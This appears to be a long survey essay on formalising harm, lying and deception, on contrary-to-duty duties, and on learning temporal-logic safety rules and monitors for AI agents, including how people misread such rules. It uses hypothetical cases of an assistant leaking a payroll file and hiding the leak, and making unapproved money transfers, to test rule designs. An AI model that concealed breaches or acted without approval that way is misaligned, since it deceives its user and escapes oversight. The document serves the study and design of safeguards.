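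The default utility used by Beckers and colleagues also separates harming someone from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but most people wouldn't call this harm. Beckers and colleagues agree, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. A waiter in the United States does expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, whereas in much of Europe she doesn't. Both cases can have the same causal structure and utilities. When they do, a rule written only in terms of causes and utilities can't distinguish them, so someone has to supply the default.

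How a harm is assessed also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and a much worse collision. On this view, the car harmed Bob, but the only alternative was worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob could indeed have avoided the obstacle, the car harmed him when a better alternative was available.

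Each side objects to the other's definition. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, a result Beckers and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that harmless actions sometimes count as harmful under the rival definition, that it is too hard to compute outside simple models, and that it can't handle their drug example, where the dose varies continuously. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect the models used in practice to be small.

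### Lies and honest mistakes

Suppose an estate agent tells a customer that a flat has recently been renovated when it hasn't, and the customer buys it. The agent may have misread a file and believe what he says, or he may know it is false. He is lying only in the second case, but a rule that refers only to words and outcomes cannot distinguish the two, because the words, the flat and the sale are the same in both.

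Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews attempts to define such differences in logic. The definition of lying that he rates highest, which Sakama and colleagues published in 2010, has three parts:

C(i, j, p) and B(i, not p) and I(i, B(j, p)).

The speaker *i* communicates *p* to the listener *j*, believes that *p* is false, and intends *j* to believe *p*. The formula does not require *p* to be false. If the estate agent's information is out of date and someone has renovated the flat, he has still lied, although what he said was true. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) notes that philosophers recognise this case too.

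Deception differs from lying because it has to succeed but doesn't need a statement. If the customer is a carpenter who can see that the wooden floor is poor, the estate agent may lie about its quality without deceiving her. He may also deceive another customer by remarking, truthfully, that the floor shines brightly, in the hope that she will take it for a good one. If E(i, q) means that *i* brings about *q*, one can write Heidenreich's conditions for deception roughly as

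B(i, not p) and I(i, B(j, p)) and E(i, B(j, p)).

A filter that compares statements with the facts would miss the remark about the floor.

The grammar must also allow "not" both inside and outside the belief operator. "He believes that the tenants were not satisfied" differs from "he does not believe that they were satisfied". A speaker who says that tenants he never met were satisfied fits only the second. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call such a claim *bullshit*, and Sakama and colleagues' definition of lying doesn't cover it.

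Even with the right grammar, someone has to determine whether B(i, not p) is true when *i* is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief, but warns that doing this can be significantly harder for language models than for people or animals. One run is seldom enough to decide, so if the estate agent were a model, a tester might ask it about the flat on behalf of the owner, a builder and a rival buyer, and see which belief explained all its answers. Others hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents it, which would make detectors on a model's activations more relevant.

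A second approach leaves out the speaker's beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as a signal from the system that leads someone to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system. This is easier to check, since one can ask the customer what she believed and see who gained. But if the estate agent earns a commission, the definition covers his honest mistake as well as his lie. It is useful for preventing the customer's loss, but not for deciding whether to trust the estate agent again.

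A designer could also use a substitute for belief, such as "the assistant has read a document that contradicts this statement". A rule with the operator *once* could then block many lies. The rule would miss falsehoods that the model could detect only from its training, and it would block true statements if the document was wrong.

### Duties that follow a breach

Suppose the assistant must never send a confidential file to an outsider, but if it does, it must tell the user. It leaks the payroll file in two runs, reporting the leak in the first and concealing it in the second. Both runs break the rule "never leak", so that rule gives no reason to prefer the first. The user also needs a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which comes into force when someone breaks another obligation. Legislation contains such duties too. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) discusses Article 20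 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to take corrective action when a high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act.

Logicians have had trouble with such duties since Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known logic of obligation, has an operator O for "it is obligatory that". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses an example about an apology, which runs as follows:

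1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologise.
3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep your promise.

These four sentences seem consistent. But in Standard Deontic Logic, the first two imply that you ought not to apologise and the last two imply that you ought to, and the logic rules out such conflicts.

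LTL has no operator for obligation, so this particular contradiction doesn't arise. One can simply write "always (leak → eventually told)". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that temporal logic misrepresents norms all the same. He invents a privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected information before looking at it excuses the collection.
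3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the offence of collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

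He then translates the act into LTL. A prohibition becomes "always not", and a permission becomes "eventually", because deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition. The third section becomes "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information" and "if someone eventually collects personal information, someone eventually collects medical information". The organisation collected both, so its run satisfies every formula in the translation, and the logic classifies the run as compliant even though it is illegal.

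Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because being allowed to do something is different from eventually doing it. They sort all runs correctly with three LTL formulas:

- *Fully compliant*: always (court order, or neither kind of collection).
- *Weakly compliant*: at some point the organisation collects personal information without an order, but it always destroys such information later, and it never collects medical information without an order.
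- *Violating*: at some point without an order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

Every run fits exactly one of these. The reply succeeds by the definition of expressibility used so far, since an LTL formula is true of exactly the harmful runs. Governatori had already partly conceded the point. He wrote that his example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that the paradox also appears in Standard Deontic Logic. But he considered it useless to work out which runs are illegal and then write formulas to match, because people would already have done the legal reasoning. The abstract of a later talk, ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, repeats that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms.

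His complaint matters in practice when the law changes. Suppose an amendment also permits people to collect personal information with the owner's consent. Under the third section, they may then collect medical information too. In Alechina and colleagues' formulas, both prohibitions refer directly to the court order, so someone has to notice the connection and change both. A logic with an operator for permission could derive the second change from the first. A learner given only runs and verdicts has no access to this connection, even if it finds a formula that classifies every run correctly.

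When breaches repeat, one report can satisfy "always (leak → eventually told)" for several leaks, just as one confirmation could cover several payments. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an LTL-based system in which a norm can't become active again after a violation, so the system creates a new copy each time. For the assistant, each copy could include the name of the leaked file.

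Penalties in reinforcement learning can also handle these duties badly. If an agent receives the same penalty whenever it is violating a norm, it gains nothing by reporting a leak. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests that penalties should perhaps depend on how much of a set of norms the agent has violated, but leaves open whether an agent could learn such cases without further supervision.

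Ordinary records may contain few breaches, and so little evidence of what an agent does after one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore forces the agent to break its first duty, then checks from the resulting state whether the second duty holds. The user could test her assistant similarly by staging a leak of a dummy payroll file and seeing whether the assistant reports it to her.

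## What a learner returns when the harm lies outside its grammar

Suppose the user has 100 recorded runs of the assistant, each with one transfer. She approved 90 of the transfers beforehand, and she labels the 10 runs with unapproved transfers harmful. The learner's grammar can describe only the present action, and every predicate has the same value for all 100 transfers, so a rule must allow all of them or forbid all of them. The most accurate rule allows them, which is right for 90% of the runs but misses all 10 harmful ones. Forbidding them would prevent those 10 but also stop 90 payments that the user wanted.

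A rule *under-blocks* if it permits harmful behaviour and *over-blocks* if it forbids harmless behaviour. Any rule in this grammar must under-block or over-block these transfers. The output doesn't reveal the problem, because the learner returns an ordinary rule with a score, just as it would if the grammar were adequate.

### How the score picks the error

If missing a harmful run costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, allowing transfers costs 10*c* and forbidding them costs 90. The learner therefore forbids transfers when *c* is above 9. Learners that don't set such a cost explicitly still set one through the score they maximise. Ma and colleagues rank rules by their F1 score for unsafe runs. Nguyen and colleagues use a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. On the 100 runs, these scores favour opposite rules:

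| Rule | Accuracy | F1 for harmful runs | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow transfers | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Forbid transfers | 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The choice can also depend on unrelated harms. Suppose the data contain another 100 harmful runs, in which the assistant deletes the user's files, and the learner has a rule that catches all of them without false alarms. Its F1 is now 0.95 if it allows transfers and 0.71 if it forbids them. A learner that maximises F1 would therefore forbid transfers in the original data but allow them in the enlarged data, even though the transfers are the same in both.

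A learner given only demonstrations of good behaviour can return fewer rules. The demonstrations include approved transfers, so if no demonstration may violate the rule, the rule has to allow all transfers.

The learner may also find a substitute for the missing fact. Suppose the vocabulary has the predicate "the amount exceeds 500 pounds", which is true of 8 of the 10 unapproved transfers and 5 of the 90 approved ones. The rule "forbid transfers above 500 pounds" makes 7 errors and beats both earlier rules on all three scores. But it permits an unapproved payment of 400 pounds. And if the user begins paying rent of 900 pounds, it will block the rent every month, even when she has approved it.

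### Boxes around what the experts did

The one-class decision trees of Baert and colleagues learn only from expert demonstrations. The input is a list of numerical features, such as position or speed, for each step of the experts' runs. For each feature, the method estimates the density of the experts' values and divides the feature's range into intervals around the peaks. It splits the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division, then repeats this inside each part. Each path through the finished tree describes a box, and the learned formula forbids everything outside the boxes. The grammar can therefore compare features of the present step with constants, but it can't refer to earlier steps.

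The paper wrongly argues that the boxes form a convex set, in which a straight line between any two safe points stays inside the set. It relies on the claim that a union of convex sets is convex, which is false in general and in its own example of the agent crossing a square. One box there covers *x* from 0.1 to 0.7 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other covers *x* from 0.7 to 0.9 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.9. The points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) are both safe, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), is forbidden. The method therefore loses a theoretical guarantee about average behaviour that depends on convexity. It can still train an agent, because the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step that breaks the formula. The L-shape formed by the two boxes is useful here, since any convex region containing both would include (0.4, 0.6).

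After training, the method drops conditions that the reward-seeking agent rarely broke, because the area they cover probably offers little reward. It keeps conditions that the agent often broke, because the experts probably gave up reward to respect them, which makes them likely to be real constraints.

The method can discard a real constraint that matters once the goal changes. In the square, the agent starts near the bottom left and heads for the top right. Suppose the strip along the bottom edge is dangerous. The agent has no reason to go there, so the method drops the condition that excludes the strip. If someone then reuses the formula for an agent that has to collect something from the bottom edge, the formula permits the dangerous route.

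Baert and colleagues tested how well constraints transfer, using simulated robots that either drive to a goal or push a box to one while avoiding hazards. For the simpler of their two robots, the averages were:

| Task used to learn the constraints | Task used to train the agent | Reward | Cost of entering hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Drive | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Push | Drive | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push | Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
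| Drive | Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Constraints from the pushing task blocked too much in the driving task, where the robot stayed safe but achieved almost nothing. Constraints from the driving task blocked too little in the pushing task and doubled the cost without raising the reward. Transfer between robots on the same task was uneven. The simple robot earned a reward of 12.2 with the driving constraints of a more complex, car-like robot. The car-like robot earned only 4.9 with the simple robot's constraints, compared with 15.1 with its own.

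The grammar probably didn't cause the failure, because the features include sixteen distance sensors that each read 1 when the robot is in a hazardous area, and an "or" of sixteen conditions should describe the harm. But the learned formula for driving also limits speed and acceleration. The experts never exceeded certain values, and a learner that sees only good behaviour can't tell whether they were following a rule or a habit.

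A formula learned from recordings of German motorway traffic has the same problem. It forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 kilometres an hour), so a car that obeyed it couldn't slow down for a traffic jam. Another condition pushes a car in the right-hand lane to move left when the next lane is empty, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable. Agents trained with the formula still left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents with a hand-designed reward.

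### A game between formulas and agents

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns constraints with temporal operators. In one of its tasks, an agent has to reach a goal, always avoid red regions, and avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. If the demonstrations include runs that cross blue after green, a learner whose grammar can refer only to the agent's current position would have to permit blue regions everywhere or reject a demonstration.

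Their grammar has "and", "or", *next*, *eventually*, *always*, *until* and *release* (the last of these requires one condition to hold up to and including the step at which another becomes true, or forever). The basic predicates compare one feature with a threshold that the learner chooses. The method alternates between two tasks:

1. Find a formula that every expert run satisfies and that as many of the trained agents' runs as possible violate.
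2. Train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that formula.

An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut supplies the example that the next formula has to exclude. The method finds formulas with a genetic algorithm, which starts with small ones such as "always *p*" and "*p* until *q*", exchanges parts between them, and inserts, replaces or removes operators. It also tunes the thresholds and penalises long formulas. A formula's basic score is the share of the agents' runs that violate it, but the score drops to zero if any expert run violates it, so a single careless demonstration can rule out the true constraint.

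During training, an agent must track which parts of a temporal formula it has already satisfied, so the method turns the formula into a finite automaton and adds the automaton's state to the agent's observations. It also spreads the penalty for a violation over every step of the run, since it may not be clear until the end whether the run violates the formula. After several rounds, the method returns the formula that trains the agent to act most like the experts.

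For the coloured regions, the true rule was "always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green". The method returned "(always avoid red, and avoid blue) until reaching green", with slightly different distances. If a run starts at green, the returned formula is true immediately, even if the agent later enters a red region, which the true rule forbids. Of the runs that obeyed the returned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule.

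In another task, the agent had to visit red, green and blue in that order. The learner returned the formula "((eventually blue) until green) until red". A run that starts at red and never visits green or blue satisfies this formula. The search would detect this error only if one of the agents' own runs behaved that way. Of the runs that obeyed the formula, 18.5% broke the true rule. The average rate over four examples, one from each task, was 7.8%.

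The agents themselves did worse in new environments because they did not always obey the formulas. When a robot had to insert a peg into a tilted hole, 63.3% of their runs violated the true rule, although mostly by small amounts. Three other methods learned a numerical cost for each state and action, and their agents violated the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs in every new environment. With two of these methods, the agents earned high rewards in some tasks because they largely ignored the constraint. One of the two used the same kind of game as Cho and colleagues, which suggests that the richer grammar accounts for much of the difference, although the agents were also trained differently. The experimenters gave every method features chosen to suit the true rules, so the tests don't show what happens when a predicate is missing.

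### Repairing rules with labelled runs

AutoSpec, the system that Ma and colleagues built, starts from rules that experts have already written and revises them with labelled runs. Its grammar permits rules that join predicates and their negations with "and", and it treats a run as unsafe if any rule matches any event. Each round works as follows:

1. The system compares the rules' verdicts with the labels and collects the missed unsafe runs and the false alarms.
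2. An inductive logic programming solver looks for the simplest combination of predicates that is true of every missed run and of no false alarm.
3. The system uses those predicates to make candidate edits. It can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
4. It scores every candidate on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

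The system compares candidates by F1, then by precision, then by the number of unresolved errors, then by the number of rules. In the paper's small example, the initial rule blocks every network call. This stops harmless scripts that download software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. The system then adds a separate rule for the credential-stealing script that the network-call predicate misses.

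If this learner started with "forbid transfers" and the 100 runs, it would find 90 false alarms, but no predicate could separate them from the 10 correct alarms. No edit would improve the score, so the learner would return the rule unchanged. If it started with a rule set that allowed transfers, adding "forbid transfers" would raise F1 from 0 to 0.18, so it would accept the edit.

The experts' own rules failed in opposite ways in the two domains Ma and colleagues tested. For an agent that runs code, they raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe run. For a household robot, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. The revised rules raised two false alarms and missed no unsafe runs for code, and raised four false alarms and missed three unsafe runs for the robot. A language model that classified the runs after seeing ten labelled examples missed 12 unsafe code runs, and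 for the robot it raised nine false alarms and missed four unsafe runs.

The paper describes these as tests on fresh runs, but the robot data set contains only 52 unsafe runs and all of them are in the test, so the robot figures are probably too favourable. In a separate experiment, the system learned from 70% of the runs and classified the remaining 30%, with an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot.

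The grammar has no operator for the order of steps, so a rule against reading credentials and then calling an outside service would need a predicate that records the earlier step. Ma and colleagues suggest writing such predicates and regard temporal operators as a natural extension of the grammar.

### Waiting for evidence

Nguyen and colleagues designed a learner, VEPA, that can abstain. Each of its rules gives the verdict "allow" or "refuse". After each round of use, people reveal the correct verdict for half of the events. A language model then proposes up to 30 changes to the rules, and an ordinary program checks each one.

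The program rejects a change if an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could both match the same event, even one that has never happened. For example, "allow approved emails" conflicts with "refuse confidential emails to outsiders", because an approved email could be confidential and addressed to an outsider. The model has to narrow one of the rules, so this system doesn't need the tie-breaker that decision sets use. Among the changes that pass, the program looks for a good balance between fixing recent mistakes and preserving correct decisions.

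A new rule has no effect until enough evidence supports it. The program initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the rule's error rate *q*. After *s* examples that agree with the rule and *m* that contradict it, the estimate of *q* follows a Beta(1 + *m*, 1 + *s*) distribution. The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 0.05. That takes 13 supporting examples if there are no contradictions, about 32 with one contradiction and about 51 with two.

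Nguyen and colleagues include a field for authorisation, so their grammar can express the rule about approval. Without that field, "Allow transfers" would have 90 supporting examples and 10 contradictions among the same 100 transfers, giving a median error of about 0.11. "Refuse transfers" would have a median error of about 0.89. Neither rule would become active, so the system would abstain and, in one version, pass the event to a language model. That model also reads the raw record, so it may notice that the user never approved the transfer.

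This protection disappears when the harm is rare. If only one transfer in 100 were unapproved, "allow transfers" would have 99 supporting examples and one contradiction. The rule would become active and permit every unapproved transfer from then on.

In tests on three collections of agent records, VEPA's active rules eventually covered between 80% and 89% of new events. On a mixture of all three, VEPA achieved a macro-averaged F1 of 0.86 on covered events. On the same events, the best competitor, which stored its policy in ordinary language, scored 0.80, and RIPPER, an older rule learner that saw the same fields, scored 0.79. The comparison favours VEPA somewhat because it uses only events for which VEPA had enough evidence to activate a rule.

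On one of the three collections, F1 for covered events was only 0.76. If those events were split about evenly between safe and unsafe, as the whole collection was, roughly a quarter of the decisions were wrong, far above the evidence test's 5% target. One likely reason, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system judges a rule partly on the examples that led the language model to propose it, so the rule looks more reliable than it is. The model that fills in the fields also makes mistakes.

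### Detecting that a grammar is too small

With a grammar for single actions, one can use records with identical predicate values but opposite labels to calculate the fewest errors any rule could make, as CORELS does. For the 100 transfers, this minimum is 10, so if a learner makes 12 errors, a better search could remove at most two.

The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues flipped each label with a probability of 0.1 to simulate reviewers' mistakes. If they did this to 100 identical harmless transfers, about 10 would be labeled "harmful", and the data would look just like the user's 100 runs. Counting can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check whether the 10 runs have anything in common that the predicates leave out.

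This calculation is less useful with temporal grammars, because long runs rarely match exactly. Researchers in program synthesis, where software searches for a program that meets a specification, call a task *unrealizable* if no program in the permitted grammar meets the specification. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, give tests that can show a task is unrealizable for several fragments of linear temporal logic (LTL). In their setting, each step of a run is one letter from a finite alphabet, and formulas don't use "not". The formula has to be true of the positive runs, here the harmful ones, and false of the others.

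With "and" and "or" in the grammar, no formula can separate a harmful run from a safe one in these cases:

- **With *eventually* only:** both runs start with the same step, and the steps of the harmful run occur in the same order within the safe run, ignoring repetitions.
- **With *eventually* and *always*:** the runs become identical when consecutive repetitions are merged.
- **With *next*, and with or without *eventually*:** the safe run begins with the whole harmful run.
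- **With *next* and *always*, and with or without *eventually*:** the safe run is the harmful run, possibly with its last step repeated.

Suppose the assistant reads an invoice and transfers the money without approval in one run, and reads, gets approval and transfers in another. Every step of the harmful run also occurs, in the same order, in the safe run, so any rule built only from *eventually*, "and" and "or" that is true of the harmful run is also true of the safe one. Adding *always* allows the rule "always (read or transfer)", which is true of the harmful run and false of the safe one.

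If no pair of runs in the sample fails the relevant test, some formula fits the whole sample. For each harmful run, we can join with "and" the formulas that separate it from each safe run, then join the results with "or". The test is therefore exact for the labelled runs, but a formula that fits them may not work on new ones. With *next*, a formula can spell out each harmful run step by step. Such a formula would catch the ten unapproved transfers in the sample but probably miss the eleventh, which happens at a different point in its run. A designer usually wants to know whether a *short* formula fits, which is much harder to determine.

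Errors that remain after learning don't prove that the grammar is too small, because AutoSpec, VEPA and the genetic search of Cho and colleagues all examine only some of the possible rules.

VEPA's language model is instructed to propose the best change it can when the fields can't distinguish two examples with opposite labels, and to explain the limitation in a note. The note can become part of the prompt for the next round, but the fields stay fixed during use, so the two examples remain indistinguishable unless a person reads the note and adds a field that separates them.

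### The price of a larger grammar

Mascle and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether some formula with at most *k* symbols fits a sample. They classified every fragment of LTL that uses any selection of *next*, *eventually*, *always*, "and" and "or". For a fixed alphabet, the problem is solvable in polynomial time unless the fragment contains one of these pairs:

- *next* and "and"
- *next* and "or"
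- *eventually* and "and"
- *always* and "or"

The problem is NP-complete with any of these pairs, so no method is efficient on every sample unless P = NP. The easy fragments can express very little. A formula with only *always* and "and", for example, can express only that the first step, or every step, is a particular letter. Even the formula for a possible leak, "eventually (read the payroll file and eventually email an outsider)", contains one of the hard pairs.

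Suppose one harmful run consists of the actions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and three safe runs are the same except that the first lacks 1 and 2, the second lacks 2 and 3, and the third lacks 4. A formula built from *eventually* and "and" can exclude a safe run by mentioning an action that the run lacks. The formula "eventually (2 and eventually 4)" matches the harmful run and excludes all three safe runs, because the first two lack 2 and the third lacks 4. In general, the learner has to find the smallest set of actions that includes at least one missing from each safe run. This is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete.

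Accepting a longer formula doesn't always make the problem easy. If P ≠ NP and the alphabet can grow with the sample, no efficient method for this fragment can guarantee a formula less than about ln *n* times as long as the shortest, where *n* is the number of safe runs. For 1,000 safe runs, that factor is almost seven. For *next* with "and", an efficient method always returns a formula at most three times as long as the shortest.

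The obvious method is to try every formula in order of length. Mascle and colleagues bound the number of formulas with at most *k* symbols by (4*a* + 20)^*k*, where *a* is the number of letters. With three letters, the bound is about 34 million for five symbols and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

The number of examples needed grows much more slowly. By a standard result in learning theory, if a learner chooses among *N* rules and finds one that fits (ln *N* + 3)/0.05 random examples, that rule has an error rate below 5% with about 95% confidence. For the two formula lengths above, this is about 410 and 750 examples. Doubling the length less than doubles the number of examples but multiplies the bound on the number of formulas by 34 million. However, as with the guarantee for rule lists learned from samples, the rule could still miss every case of a rare harm.

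Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, allow several predicates to be true at the same step, as most rule languages for agents do. The learning problem is then NP-complete for every choice of *binary* operators, which join two formulas, if a formula may use any number of them. This holds even when "or" is the only binary operator, which is an easy case when each step is a single letter. Choosing the fewest predicates that cover all the harmful actions is already a hitting set problem, so the difficulty doesn't come from the temporal part of the rules.

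Bordais and colleagues also show that learning LTL formulas takes only polynomial time if the designer fixes the number of binary operators in advance. For computation tree logic, which can also describe what might happen next from a given state, the problem remains NP-complete even with that limit if the grammar includes *next*. But the harm in the 100 runs needs only LTL and one binary operator, since "(not approved) until transfer" is true of exactly the 10 unapproved runs.

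## Whether people can read the rules correctly

The formula "(not approved) until transfer" is true of exactly the 10 unapproved transfers, but the user may still reject it, or install a worse one, if she misreads it. Designers often defend simple rule languages on the ground that people can inspect the rules. Inspecting a rule can mean three different tasks. Take the rule "block transfers above 1,000 pounds unless the user has approved them":

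- *Predicting a verdict.* Given an approved transfer of 1,200 pounds, the reader works out that the rule allows it.
- *Spotting a wrong rule.* The reader knows that the user can't afford to lose more than 1,000 pounds in total, and sees that the rule permits two unapproved transfers of 900 pounds.
- *Noticing a missing harm.* The reader realises that no rule stops the assistant from emailing the payroll file to a stranger.

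A reader needs only the rule and one case to predict a verdict, but she has to consider everything the rule permits to spot that the rule is wrong. She can notice that a harm is missing from the rules only if she has an idea, from outside the rules, of what could go wrong.

### Rule lists against decision sets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well people understand the decision sets that their program learns. They recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else. Each student saw either a decision set or a rule list learned from the same medical records. In two questions, students described the patients to whom the rules assign a given disease. In ten true-or-false questions, they judged whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

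| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

One common mistake with rule lists was to explain a rule without considering the rules before it. In the assistant's rule list, for example, the rule against emailing strangers comes after one that allows every approved action. Someone who reads only the emailing rule will expect the list to block even approved emails to strangers.

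Without a limit on size, rule lists and decision sets can express the same harms from single actions, so expressive power doesn't explain the gap. Order probably explains much of it, but other differences between the groups may also contribute. Two different programs learned the rules, so the two groups read different content. The marking guidelines also leave out the tie-breaker for conflicting rules in a decision set. A student with a decision set could apparently get full marks without working out how it classifies a patient who matches the rules for two diseases, whereas a student with a rule list had to work out the effect of the order.

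### Length and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied one kind of complexity at a time. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take too long on any question. The decision sets described the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or said whether changing one fact would change the result of the check.

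Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each new concept (an intermediate condition that several rules use) added about six. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the decision set named and defined its concepts separately than when each rule spelled them out. Predicate invention, which shortens a set of rules by defining helpers such as *inv*, may therefore slow readers down.

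None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they may have taken longer over the harder rules. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, and participants got fewer of them right.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with linear weights, which multiply each feature by a number and add up the results. Its 340 online participants learned how an AI model classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Another 300 people had failed a comprehension test. Each participant made 40 predictions, then tried 40 times to alter the model's classification by changing one feature. The session took 51 minutes on average.

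With the tree in view, participants predicted 79% of the mushroom classifications and 75% of the wine classifications correctly. Without it, they predicted 64% of each, so they could apply the rules better than they could remember them. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and people who could see them scored only 66% on the mushrooms. On the wines, participants were better at changing a feature when they used weights, succeeding 44% of the time compared with 27% for trees.

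These scores understate how well people read the trees. The model was a neural network, and the tree matched its output on only 90% of cases, so a perfect reader of the tree would have scored 90% on prediction. A change that altered the tree's output might also have left the network's output unchanged. Readers of an agent's constraint rules don't have this problem, because the rules themselves determine the decision.

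### Misreadings of temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) to an audience that partly knew it, and the audience didn't notice. The team then surveyed 158 students of applied logic and 29 researchers over two years. In the first round, students wrote questions for one another, which revealed likely misunderstandings. Later rounds tested three skills: deciding whether a run satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula from an English description. Students in the second round took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions.

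In these later rounds, students described 23% to 24% of the formulas incorrectly, and researchers 15%. When writing formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%. Four of the mistakes are easy to reproduce with the assistant's rules.

"(Not approved) until transfer" is true only if a transfer happens. About half the students in the second round, and nine of the 11 in the fourth, thought an "until" formula could be true even if its second condition never came true. Someone who reads the formula this way will think it also describes a run in which the assistant reads one email and stops, with no approval and no transfer. She may reject a correct rule because she expects it to block harmless runs.

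Other people assumed that the first condition has to become false when the second becomes true. They would read the formula as requiring an approval to arrive at the same step as the transfer. The formula is true of the run "read the invoice, transfer without approval", but these readers would judge it false and conclude that the rule misses the harm it describes.

The participants' most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Mistakes of this kind affected 64 of their 398 formulas. The formula "transfer → once approved" applies only to the first step of a run. If the assistant reads an invoice and then makes an unapproved transfer, the formula is still true, because the first step isn't a transfer. A reader who assumes the missing "always" will accept a rule that permits almost every unapproved transfer.

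Suppose the user wants the assistant to pay an invoice exactly once. The formula "eventually (pay and next always (not pay))" allows more than one payment. It is true of the run "read, pay, pay, confirm", because the second payment has no payment after it. The formula needs another condition to rule out earlier payments, and experienced researchers have also made the mistake of leaving it out.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 further answers. These are the shares of wrong answers in four of their five surveys:

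| Group | Matching a run to a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of temporal logic, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| People at or connected with a research symposium on LTL | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. In every group, matching was easiest and writing was hardest. People can therefore predict fairly well whether one run satisfies a formula and still fail to say in general what the formula requires.

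Some mistakes were specific to finite runs. One formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. No finite run with a red light can satisfy this, since each red step needs another one two steps later. Seven answers missed that the formula forbids red altogether.

### Judging whether a rule prevents a known harm

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can spot a wrong rule. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but has numerical thresholds and time windows. The paper quotes a learned formula that imposes one of two requirements on a run, depending on whether a coordinate stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

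The 62 participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted one team's moves. To win, the team had to avoid its opponents, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, whether a plan could obey it and still lose, or whether no plan could obey it. Each participant judged 30 cases.

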